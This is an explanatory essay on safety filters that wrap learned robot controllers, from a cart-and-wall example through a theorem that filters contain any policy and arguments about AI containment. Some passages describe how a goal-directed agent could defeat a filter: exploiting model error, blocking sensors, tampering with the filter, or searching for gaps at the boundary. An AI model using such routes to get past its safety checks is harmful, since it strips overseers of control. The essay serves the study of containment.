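# Whether physical safety envelopes constrain a goal-directed learned agent

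## Safe sets, safety filters and learned agents

A safety filter checks each command from a robot's controller and replaces any command that would leave the machine unable to avoid an accident. Engineers have built such filters for road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and walking robots. The controller may be a person, a hand-written program or a neural network. The filter works the same way for all of them because its only inputs are the machine's physical condition and the command. This makes filters attractive for learned controllers, which are very hard to verify, but it also means that the filter has no information about the controller's goal. It is unclear whether physical limits alone can contain a controller that pursues a goal capably and perhaps wrongly.

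### States, failures and the safe set

The state of a system is the set of physical quantities the filter tracks, such as positions and speeds. The dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and command into the next state. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) write this rule as x′ = f(x, u, d), where x is the state, u is the command and d is a disturbance that stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as wind, worn motors and errors in the equations. A robust filter assumes some bound on d, and its guarantee holds for disturbances within that bound.

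The failure set contains the states that the designers say must never occur. For a self-driving car, it might include every position off the road.

A machine can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but which no driver or computer can now stop in time. Engineers therefore work with a smaller region, the safe set, which contains only the states from which some sequence of control actions can keep the system out of the failure set indefinitely. From every state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the system in the set. Control theorists call a set with this property controlled-invariant. The property allows a filter that checks one step at a time to guarantee safety at every future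 step.

A safe set is usually easy to find, since a robot that never moves stays in one. Finding one large enough for the robot to do its job is harder. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not establish that merging onto a moderately busy highway was safe. The ideal is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which safety is still possible. A perfect filter enforces exactly this set, blocking every unsafe command and changing no safe one. A safe set and the filter that enforces it together form a physical safety envelope.

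### A cart and a wall

A cart moves along a straight track that ends at a wall. Its state consists of its distance d to the wall in metres and its speed v towards the wall in metres per second. The command u is an acceleration between −1 m/s² (full braking) and 1 m/s². The failure set contains every state with d below zero, where the cart would be inside the wall.

Under full braking the cart needs v²/2 metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if v² is at most 2d. Define

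h = 2d − v².

The safe set is then every state with h ≥ 0. Hobbs and colleagues analyse the same system and identify it as the maximal safe set. For a cart moving toward the wall, the speed limit is 2 m/s at a distance of 2 m and 1 m/s at half a metre. A cart rolling away from the wall is safe at any speed, as long as d is non-negative. A cart that is 1 m away and moving toward the wall at 2 m/s has h = −2. It is already outside the safe set because it will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

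The simplest filter does nothing until h reaches zero and then brakes the cart. The rate of change of h is −2v(1 + u), so at the boundary only u = −1 stops h from falling further. This is an instance of Nagumo's 1942 theorem that a set of this kind stays invariant exactly when h does not decrease anywhere on its boundary. A filter that acts only at the boundary must switch instantly from no interference to full braking. If the controller keeps pushing outward, the command can flip back and forth between the two extremes, which engineers call chattering.

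A barrier function gives a smoother filter. It is a function h of the state, non-negative exactly on the safe set, whose permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. For the cart, suppose the designer requires the rate of change of h to be at least −2h. Substituting gives −2v(1 + u) ≥ −2(2d − v²), and solving for u gives

u ≤ (2d − v²)/v − 1.

Now let a controller propose full acceleration, u = 1, when the cart is 2 m from the wall.

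| Speed (m/s) | h | Largest u the condition allows | Command the cart receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | about 0.17 | about 0.17 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −1 | −1 (full braking) |

At this distance the filter leaves the proposal unchanged at speeds up to about 1.24 m/s and makes the cart slow down above about 1.56 m/s. The upper limit on u never falls below −1 while h is non-negative, so the filter never requires more braking than the cart can provide. The factor 2 in −2h is a design choice, and a larger factor would let the cart approach the wall faster and brake later.

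*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), applies the same condition to a vehicle that starts 8 m from the wall at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its controller lets it coast. By the survey's formulas, a filter that acts only at the boundary starts braking 3.6 m from the wall, at the full 5 m/s². The barrier version starts braking at 6.6 m and slows the vehicle more smoothly. Both prevent a collision.

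### How engineers build filters

A line of algebra gives the cart's maximal safe set, but for most robots of practical interest nobody can compute that set. The methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis comes closest to the perfect filter. It treats safety as a game between a controller that keeps the system out of the failure set and a disturbance that pushes it in. A computer works backwards in time over a grid of states to find the best safety margin the controller can secure from each state against the worst disturbance. The states with a non-negative margin make up the maximal safe set, up to numerical error, and the same calculation yields a policy for staying inside it. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, which at a hundred grid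 points each makes a trillion points. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answer for larger systems, but a filter that relies on the network's estimate alone loses the safety guarantee.

Barrier functions shift work to the designer, who has to supply h. At every step, the filter then solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one. For a large class of systems this is a quadratic program, which can be solved quickly enough to control very fast machines. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues show a barrier-function filter keeping a racing drone inside a virtual fence at 100 km/h using only onboard computing. The main weakness is that valid functions are hard to find. No general method produces them, motor limits make the search harder, and hand-built functions tend to cover much less than the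 maximal safe set.

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set. Before passing a command, it searches for a backup plan that begins with that command and ends, within a fixed time, in a small region already known to be safe, such as standing still. If such a plan exists, the filter passes the command; otherwise it substitutes the nearest command that has one. The machine may never carry out the plan, but it must always have one available. How far ahead the filter plans affects what it permits. In one of the KIT examples, the filter plans 1.5 seconds ahead. The vehicle can slow by at most 7.5 m/s in that time, so the filter rules out any speed above 7.5 m/s, however far away the wall is. The filter must also solve a planning problem at every control step, and for nonlinear machines neither the solving time nor the solver's success is certain.

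Runtime assurance is the broader practice of pairing an unverified primary controller with a monitor and a simple, trusted backup. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in which a filter predicts the next state under the proposed command, passes the command unaltered if that state is safe, and otherwise applies the backup. Runtime assurance has also been used in flight. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a runtime assurance system that had been in service on those jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up,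 recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Wabersich and colleagues compared the methods on a single inverted pendulum with a weak motor. For six seconds the incoming command alternated between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, to try to drive the pendulum past its limits. Every filter kept it within them, but they differed in how much they interfered. A basic switch to a backup controller chattered and confined the pendulum to a small part of the allowed region. Reachability let it use a much larger part and intervened less often. The barrier function removed the chatter but kept the pendulum to a smaller region than reachability did. The predictive filter interfered least of the practical designs when it planned 20 steps ahead, but was among the most intrusive when it planned only two. The 20-step version needed several orders of magnitude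 more online computation than the other methods. An idealized filter that knew all the future commands did far better than any of these, intervening only during roughly the first two seconds. Even a good deployed filter has to act on the present command without knowing what the controller will propose next.

### Learned policies and why engineers wrap them

In control engineering, a policy is any rule that maps a system's state to a command. A learned policy is one produced by training on data, typically as a neural network. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the main training methods. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward, a numerical score for outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the policy over many trials, usually in a simulator, to increase its reward. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the actions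 of an expert, either a person or a slower controller. When a filter supervises a learned policy, that policy is the task policy, since it proposes commands to carry out the task, and the trusted backup controller is the fallback policy. Each change the filter makes to the task policy's command is an override.

Learned policies can control machines whose behaviour is too complicated for a designer to work out by hand, but they lack guarantees. The tutorial's overview of methods lists the guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the dynamics, as "none intrinsic". Even if a network trained to drive the cart braked correctly in a million test runs, that would not prove it would do so in the next one.

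Hess and colleagues explain why more testing is not enough to show that a learned agent is safe. Dangerous situations are rare, so the training data contain few of them. Conditions also change after deployment, and inspectors have no readable account of a large network's decisions to check. The paper cites estimates that showing automated driving to be acceptably safe by testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles. Commercial aviation has a stricter standard, which allows about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

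Wrapping the policy in a safety filter lets engineers focus verification on the filter, whose only job is safety. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the filter does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the check each time they retrain the controller, so they can improve the task policy for performance and leave safety to the filter. Hsu and colleagues support this division of labour with a theorem covering every task policy, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses it for policies in training. However, Hobbs and colleagues present the filter as a way to raise confidence in a system, and say it does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

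Industrial standards have moved in the same direction. The KIT survey cites ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which calls for supervisory logic that keeps AI components within predefined limits, possibly with backup functions that contain no AI. The survey also places filters within a conventional risk calculation, in which safety engineers multiply how often hazardous behaviour occurs by the chances that it leads to a critical event, that the event cannot be controlled, and that severe harm follows. A filter lowers the chance that the event cannot be controlled, ideally to zero.

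As of 2026, Hess and colleagues judge that formally verified filters have proved effective on systems with few state variables and well-structured surroundings, but that broad industrial adoption remains limited. Certifying a safe set can take as much work as validating the controller directly, which the filter was meant to make unnecessary. Someone also has to identify the harmful states first, and the filter cannot enforce requirements that nobody can express in measurable physical terms, including those about dangers that depend on what an object is or who is nearby. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reports that a Simplex design for mobile robots stayed safe under deliberately injected faults and successfully shielded a controller trained by imitation.

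None of this work requires the task policy to have a goal in any strong sense. A policy that imitates a human driver may do little more than reproduce commands that fit the current state, and if the filter overrides it at the wall, it may well propose the same command again. A goal-directed agent chooses actions by how well their expected results serve an objective, so it looks for another route when the first is blocked. Some learned systems do this explicitly, using a learned model to predict the results of several candidate plans and carrying out the most promising one. It is harder to tell whether a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning is goal-directed. It may have learned something equivalent to planning, or only a large set of reactions that earned reward in training, and good performance alone is not enough to tell which.

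The difference affects how much the standard demonstrations can show. The KIT vehicle coasts towards the wall whatever the filter does. The pendulum's hostile torque follows a fixed timetable, so an override doesn't change what the controller proposes next. A goal-directed policy on the same pendulum could choose its next torque based on the last override.

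## The argument that a filter contains any policy

The core of the case for containment is that a policy is only a source of commands, even if it plans its next command around the last override. If a filter replaces every unsafe command with a safe one, the cart stops short of the wall whether the commands come from a random-number generator, a half-trained network or an excellent planner that is trying to crash. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Donggeon David Oh, Duy Nguyen, Haimin Hu and Jaime Fernández Fisac, October 2025) makes this argument precise and also proves the less obvious result that an ideal filter does not reduce the policy's performance.

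### The theorem

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step the policy observes a state s, picks an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then draws the next state from a probability distribution that depends only on s and a. The policy's return is the expected sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

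Oh and colleagues add a set of failure states and require that the probability of ever entering it be zero. Much research on safe reinforcement learning only limits the expected penalty from failures, so a policy can stay within the limit and still crash occasionally.

Let Ω* stand for the maximal safe set. An action is safe in state s if every next state it could lead to lies in Ω*, and A_safe(s) is the set of all such actions. A perfect filter φ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action the machine carries out. For every state in Ω* it meets two conditions:

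- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever a is.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already in A_safe(s).

The filtered decision process is the original one with the filter φ built into the environment. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the next state and reward are those that φ(s, a) would produce in the original process. The policy needs no information about the filter, because an override is part of the environment's response to the proposed action.

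The theorem rests on four standing assumptions:

- Ω* is non-empty and closed, and the sets and functions involved are regular enough for the probabilities to be well defined.
- Every training episode starts in Ω*.
- The transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and it doesn't change over time either.

Three claims follow from them:

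- **Safe learning.** For any sequence of task policies that any learning algorithm produces, the system stays in Ω* forever.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
- **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible there, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

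The proof of safe learning is by induction. The system starts in Ω*, and the filter lets only safe actions through, so the next state is also in Ω*, and so is every state after it. Convergence holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply. The conditions of those proofs, such as enough exploration, must still hold with the filter in place.

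Optimality takes a little more work. In each problem, the best achievable return V from a state satisfies an equation that weighs the immediate reward against the value of the next state s′:

Filtered: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Safe policies only: V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The first condition on φ keeps φ(s, a) inside A_safe(s), and the second ensures that it takes every value in that set. So as a ranges over all possible actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, and the two equations are the same. With discounting, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal.

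Suppose the cart starts at rest 2 m from the wall and is rewarded for getting there quickly. The fastest safe trip is full acceleration for one metre, reaching about 1.41 m/s, then full braking for the last metre, which takes about 2.8 seconds in total. Now take a policy that has learned nothing about walls and proposes full acceleration in every state. Under a perfect filter, the cart accelerates until it reaches the boundary v² = 2d, one metre from the wall, and the filter then brakes it the rest of the way. The policy makes the best possible trip even though it never proposes braking. Without the filter, the cart would hit the wall at 2 m/s. The optimality claim therefore applies to the policy and filter together, and the paper's practical advice is to deploy each policy with the same filter it trained under.

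### The experiments

Oh and colleagues also tested approximate filters on Safety Gymnasium, a public set of simulated tasks for comparing safe-learning methods. In the Goal task, a small car drives to a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle inside a square wall. The car's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute the maximal safe set exactly. The team therefore trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates the safety margin, and built two filters from them.

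The value-based filter relies only on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and it allows the action only if the simulated car safely reaches a near standstill. Because a stationary car stays safe, this filter is valid even though its fallback policy is an unverified network.

The team compared both with two unfiltered methods. Soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had no safety mechanism except that a violation ended the episode. Constrained policy optimization was given a budget for violations. The team ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

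The rollout-based filter had zero violations on both tasks. The value-based filter allowed some because of errors in the network, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, the filtered policies matched soft actor-critic's return, while constrained policy optimization had a much lower return after the same number of steps and caught up only after longer training. On Circle, the policy under the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with the highest return, probably because the task rewards high speed near a wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes much of its early experience on crashes.

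These results are good but support only limited conclusions. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The safety policy was trained separately for two million steps, twenty times the Goal budget. For the value-based filter, the team tried several thresholds and kept those that gave the highest return and fewest violations. All the experiments ran in simulation, so the rollout filter presumably faced little or no model error. The task policies were ordinary learners trained on a driving reward that gave them no incentive to defeat the filter, so the evidence that it can contain a hostile policy comes from the proof rather than the experiments.

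In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) later applied the theorem to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region. Their learned filter reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. They state that the theorem gives no guarantee for the deployed controller, because its filter is learned.

### Why the policy's capability drops out

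The first condition on φ applies to every action in every safe state, regardless of what produced the action. Suppose the cart is 2 m from the wall, moving at 1.9 m/s, and the filter acts every tenth of a second. The highest acceleration that keeps the cart in the safe set at the next step is about 0.026 m/s², so the policy can affect the cart during that step only by choosing an acceleration between −1 and 0.026 m/s². A planner that can predict exactly how the filter will respond has the same range to choose from as a policy that picks at random. The planner can choose accelerations that serve its goal better, but each one leads to another safe state, where the same condition applies.

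This is why the safe-learning claim holds for any sequence of policies. The same induction works even if someone retrains the policy halfway through or replaces it with one built to cause a crash, because the theorem covers those policies too.

The guarantee also extends to some hostility from outside. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study two four-legged robots competing to reach each other's end of a small field. They define each robot's safe set as the states from which it can stay safe whatever its opponent does. Containment therefore holds even against a malicious opponent, but the safe set is smaller. The single-agent optimality result, however, doesn't carry over directly to competitive games, and their version of it holds only when both players keep to safe strategies.

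Capability does matter for the other half of the theorem. A better learner gets closer to the highest return available inside the safe set, whether or not the designers wrote the right reward.

### Five premises

To get from the theorem to a real machine, one has to assume that the machine matches the mathematics. The argument for containment then has five premises:

1. The failure set includes every harm that matters.
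2. The model error bound holds everywhere in the safe set.
3. The filter has the true state.
4. The machine executes the filter's command, and the agent cannot change that.
5. The system starts in the safe set with a working fallback policy.

If all five premises hold, no policy can make the machine cause a harm that matters. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

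Only the starting condition appears in the theorem's list of assumptions in roughly this form. The others are mostly built into the notation. The failure set is given. The transition probabilities are the real ones, so there is no model that could be wrong. The filter's input, s, is the actual state, not a sensor's estimate of it. The policy's only output is an action that passes through φ, so the formalism cannot represent an action that rewires φ. These simplifications are reasonable in a paper about learning, but they mean the proof does not address most of the difficulty of containment.

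The premise about harm is a value judgement, because no measurement can establish which outcomes matter. In the robot game of Wu and colleagues, a collision counts against whichever robot was closing on the other faster, and someone had to choose that rule. Zhang and colleagues made a similar choice when they let their humanoid fall over to avoid a person, ranking the person's safety above the robot's balance. But once the designers have decided what matters, whether the quantities the filter tracks can express it is a factual question.

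The remaining four premises are engineering claims about a particular machine, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone's values. Some are much easier to check than others. A team can confirm that a robot is standing still in an empty room before switching it on. Confirming that a model error bound holds everywhere in a safe set is much harder, because tests sample only some of the states. Designers also have to use judgement when they choose the bound. A larger bound protects against more surprises but shrinks the safe set, and how much usefulness to give up for that protection is partly a question of value.

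The fallback premise depends on several conditions. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) proves safety at all times by assuming that the filter didn't need to intervene at the first step, then carrying a safe plan forward from each step to the next. If the backup plan is to brake, the look-ahead must also exceed the stopping time, a requirement that capped the KIT vehicle's speed. A large enough disturbance can also interrupt this sequence of safe plans. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a humanoid that someone has shoved hard, there may be no safe action left, and the filter can then only look for the least harmful one.

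The theorem holds however capable the policy is, but its premises might be less likely to hold for a capable one. A clumsy policy may never reach the part of the safe set where the model is wrong, or find the one movement that blocks a sensor. A capable policy is more likely to do either if it gains something by it. No agent can get past a perfect filter, by definition, so the strongest reply to the containment argument is that a clever agent could help to make the filter imperfect.

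### What physics forbids

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, make the most ambitious case for containment. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or "do what is provably impossible". In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark similarly argues that no AI can violate the laws of physics, no matter how smart it is.

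Tegmark and Omohundro's main mechanism is the provable contract, a piece of secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before a device carries it out. This is close to a safety filter, but the AI system that recommends an action can be required to supply a proof that the action is safe, so the hardware only has to check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and they mention a verifier for mathematical proofs that takes 300 lines of code. For robots, this could make barrier functions easier to find, because an untrusted AI could propose one and a small trusted program could check it.

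They also argue that only proof is enough. They reason that even the largest computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of such a system has no proof, some way to violate it must exist. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. Passing many tests does not protect against an adversary that searches for untested cases.

An agent can't do what physics forbids, but a proof only shows what is impossible in a model, which may not match the world. Suppose the cart at the boundary, 2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, has worn brakes that deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1. It now needs 2.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. This collision is physically possible even though the proof that the filter prevents collisions contains no mistake, because the proof assumes the brakes deliver 1 m/s².

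Tegmark and Omohundro's own list of open problems includes bounding the errors that arise when a physical system is treated as a computation, proving that hardware detects every possible form of tampering, and building sensors that are provably valid. These correspond closely to the premises about model error, control of the filter and knowledge of the state. They also want people, with help from AI, to write the specifications, which would still depend on a judgement about what counts as harm. The claim from physical impossibility is therefore best read as restating the containment argument that intelligence doesn't help if the premises hold. It gives no independent reason to think they do, and critics dispute whether anyone can model the world well enough for such proofs.

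### The objection from undecidability

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) appears to show that containment is impossible in principle. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops the machine from acting when there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will do harm.

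The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop (the halting problem). For any program T, one can write a second program that first runs T and then harms people. The second program is harmful exactly when T stops. A procedure that could sort harmful programs from harmless ones would therefore also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program and could harm people.

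The natural reply to the proof is that a safety filter checks states and doesn't need to predict what a program will do. If the program from the proof controls the cart, it sends harmless commands while it runs T, whether for a minute or a century. If T ever stops, the program commands full acceleration at the wall, and the filter brakes. The filter's decision never depends on whether T stops. Some filters simulate the future, but after the proposed command they simulate only their own backup plan, not the task policy.

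The paper's definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires. The halting problem is an obstacle only because the definition demands that the control strategy let every harmless program run. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best one can hope for in practice is a small but positive error rate. However, all the errors can be harmless false alarms, such as a filter braking when it didn't have to.

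The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge gave a different answer in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which argues that the impossibility result concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Designers could likewise write an AI system that avoids running arbitrary subroutines and that others can analyse. This argument applies less well to a learned policy, since nobody wrote the network to be analysed, but it applies very well to the filter, which is the part that engineers design for verification.

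One way to test how far the reply about states goes is to move the arbitrary program out of the controller and into the surroundings. Suppose a computer beside the track runs T, and if T ever stops, a barrier drops across the rails one metre before the wall. Whether the cart can safely use that last metre now depends on whether and when T stops. No general method can compute the maximal safe set for every such T, so none can build the perfect filter. But the designers can treat the barrier as already down and make the cart stop before it. They lose a metre of track but keep the safety guarantee, so in this case undecidability undermines only the claim that the filter is optimal.

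Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem can in principle be solved for them by running the machine until it stops or repeats a state. This is usually impractical, because even a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. The same difficulty weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from finiteness, since a proof that exists may be far too long for anyone to find. A designer needs a cautious safe set that someone can compute and that still leaves the machine useful.

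For some tasks, there may be no filter that prevents harm and still leaves the machine useful. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting a superintelligence to programs that people can verify would make it useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. A filter avoids part of this objection because it restricts the machine's movements, not its internal computation. But a robot arm typing on a keyboard could keep every joint at a safe position and speed while writing a program that does great harm on another computer. To block only the harmful typing, the filter would have to determine whether any given program is harmful, which the proof rules out. A filter could enforce a simple constraint on states that keeps the arm away from the keyboard, but then the arm could not type anything useful either.

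## Why an optimizing policy presses against the boundary

A safety filter removes unsafe commands but leaves the policy's reward function unchanged. If the reward keeps rising towards the edge of the safe set, the best behaviour the filter permits lies at the edge, and better training brings the policy closer to it. An error in the model, the sensors or the brakes does the most damage at the edge.

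### The fastest safe run

Suppose the cart starts at rest 4 m from the wall and earns more reward the sooner it arrives. Without a filter, the highest-reward plan is to accelerate fully the whole way, which takes about 2.8 seconds and ends in a crash at 2.8 m/s. To stay safe, the cart has to reach the wall at zero speed, because h = 2d − v² would otherwise be negative there. In the fastest safe run, the cart accelerates fully for 2 seconds, reaching 2 m/s at 2 m from the wall, and then brakes fully for another 2 seconds.

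While the cart accelerates, h falls from 8 to 0. Full braking then holds h at 0 until the cart stops. The cart therefore has no margin for half the run, and it would hit the wall if its brakes were slightly weaker.

A more careful policy could brake the cart at 0.8 m/s² and keep some braking power in reserve. The cart would start braking a little earlier and arrive after about 4.24 seconds. The reward penalizes the extra quarter of a second and doesn't include the reserve, so an optimizer that found both runs would choose the one along the boundary.

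### A theorem about safety budgets

In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for problems with a safety budget. Each step has a cost as well as a reward. A policy π has an expected total discounted reward J_r(π) and an expected total discounted cost J_c(π), and it is permitted if J_c(π) is at most a budget B. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions where at least one policy is permitted, but no permitted policy achieves the highest reward possible without the budget. Every best permitted policy then has J_c(π) = B, so it uses the whole budget.

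The proof mixes two policies. Suppose, for contradiction, that a best permitted policy π* has a cost below B. Let π_r be a policy with the highest reward when cost is ignored. By assumption its cost is above B. Its reward must also be higher than that of π*, because otherwise π* would be a permitted policy with the highest possible reward. Now toss a biased coin before each run, and follow π_r with probability λ and π* otherwise. The mixture has

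reward (1 − λ)J_r(π*) + λJ_r(π_r), which exceeds J_r(π*) for any positive λ, and

cost (1 − λ)J_c(π*) + λJ_c(π_r), which stays within B as long as λ ≤ (B − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)).

That limit on λ is positive, so some mixture is permitted and earns more than π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* was best.

Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of two bumps per shift on average. A cautious policy makes 10 deliveries with one bump, and the highest-reward policy makes 20 with six. Using the highest-reward policy on one shift in five gives an average of 12 deliveries and two bumps, so the cautious policy is not the best one the budget permits.

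*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier version of the result, in which the policy has to remember the coin toss throughout the run. Fan and colleagues avoid the need for memory by working with the discounted share of time a policy spends on each action in each state. Any mixture of two policies' shares also matches the shares of some ordinary policy.

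The theorem describes the best policy, but a training algorithm may not find it. A neural network may be unable to represent that policy, or training may settle at a local optimum inside the limit. Some policies inside the limit also lose no reward by staying there. Fan and colleagues show that a policy can gain reward locally by using more of its budget when the small changes that raise its cost also raise its reward.

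They also built a training method on the theorem. Part of each update raises reward while keeping cost roughly constant, and another part moves the expected cost towards the budget from either side. When the policy is under budget, the second part makes it less safe by design, whether or not the extra cost raises reward. On a navigation task from Safety Gymnasium, the method earned more reward than two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two settled well below it. Fan and colleagues plot these results as learning curves for a single task and caution that the results do not establish a general ranking.

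### From budgets to hard limits

Liu and colleagues note that their result holds on average, not for each run. The delivery robot meets its budget exactly, even though it bumps into things six times on every fifth shift.

Forbidding a set of states outright amounts to setting a budget of zero. The theorem then holds only trivially, because every permitted policy has an expected cost of zero and so uses the whole budget, including one that never moves the cart. The mixing step also fails, because even a tiny probability of following a policy that can crash exceeds the budget.

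A weaker argument does carry over to hard limits. Suppose the best safe run stays at least some fixed distance inside the boundary throughout. Then any small enough change to its commands gives another safe run, which can't have a higher reward, so the best safe run is a local optimum even without the filter. Therefore, if every local optimum of the unfiltered problem leaves the safe set, the best safe run must touch the boundary somewhere.

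This argument assumes that commands can vary smoothly and that small changes in them have small effects. A cart that can only accelerate or brake fully, and can switch only once a second, may have to stop short of the boundary because one more second of acceleration would overshoot it. The argument also doesn't show how long the best run stays at the boundary. The cart spends half the trip there, but that depends on the particular dynamics and reward.

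Sometimes the best run stays well inside the boundary. Suppose the cart again starts from rest 4 m from the wall, but must stop as soon as possible at a marker 1 m from the wall. It accelerates for 1.5 m, brakes for 1.5 m, and h never falls below 2. The filter never acts, and this run would also be the best without it. The problem is therefore not "tempting", Liu and colleagues' term for a problem in which some unsafe policy gets more reward than the best safe one.

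A slightly different reward can make the best unfiltered plan unsafe. If the cart is rewarded for passing the marker quickly and doesn't have to stop there, that plan passes the marker at about 2.4 m/s, far too fast to avoid the wall. The best safe run accelerates until it reaches the boundary at 2 m, then brakes along it. The wall, the brakes and the filter are the same under both rewards, so whether a policy presses on an envelope depends on the reward as much as on the machine.

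### Reaching the boundary and trying to cross it

A policy can end up at the boundary because moving toward it earns reward, or because its goal is to cross it. Suppose two planners control the cart from 4 m away, one with the goal of arriving as early as possible and the other with the goal of hitting the wall as hard as possible. The second proposes full acceleration throughout. If the first does too, leaving the braking to the filter, their positions, speeds, proposals and overrides are identical at every instant.

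Counting overrides doesn't show whether a planner is optimizing for early arrival or for a crash. A planner optimizing for early arrival could start braking at 2 m by itself and follow the same path without any overrides, so the count here depends on whether the policy or the filter does the braking. Switching off the filter in a simulator doesn't help much either, because a planner that optimizes only arrival time will also crash if nothing stops it. The two planners behave differently when arriving early and crashing require different actions. With a reward for stopping at the marker, the planner optimizing for early arrival would brake at 2.5 m and the other would keep accelerating.

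Experiments by Liu and colleagues show how closely raising a policy's reward can coincide with making it less safe. They trained policies to respect a safety budget, without a filter, and then slightly falsified what the policies observed. One attack chose false observations to maximize the policy's reward, and another chose them to maximize its safety cost. In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two lines and incurred costs for crossing them or speeding. Without an attack, it averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16 per episode. Both attacks raised the reward to about 625 and the cost to about 184. With a simulated ant-like robot on the same kind of task, the reward-maximizing attack led to a higher safety cost than the cost-maximizing attack, 121 against 66.

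The difference between the planners' objectives affects safety only if the filter has a gap. A planner whose objective is to arrive early will use a gap if it saves time, while one whose objective is to crash can benefit from searching for gaps even when the detour takes longer.

### What filtering at the boundary does to the motion

A predictive safety filter can also chatter, switching rapidly between passing and correcting commands, when a policy keeps pushing outward. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) measured this on a small Crazyflie drone in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. The drone's controller tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 m to either side, while the filter limited the drone to 0.75 m. The standard filter corrects only the current proposed command, while their multi-step version tries to keep the total correction small across the current command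 and the next several.

| Measure | Standard filter | Filter that considers ten proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Average swing near the limit | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Corrections of at least 10%, out of 497 steps | 76 | 194 |
| Average largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |

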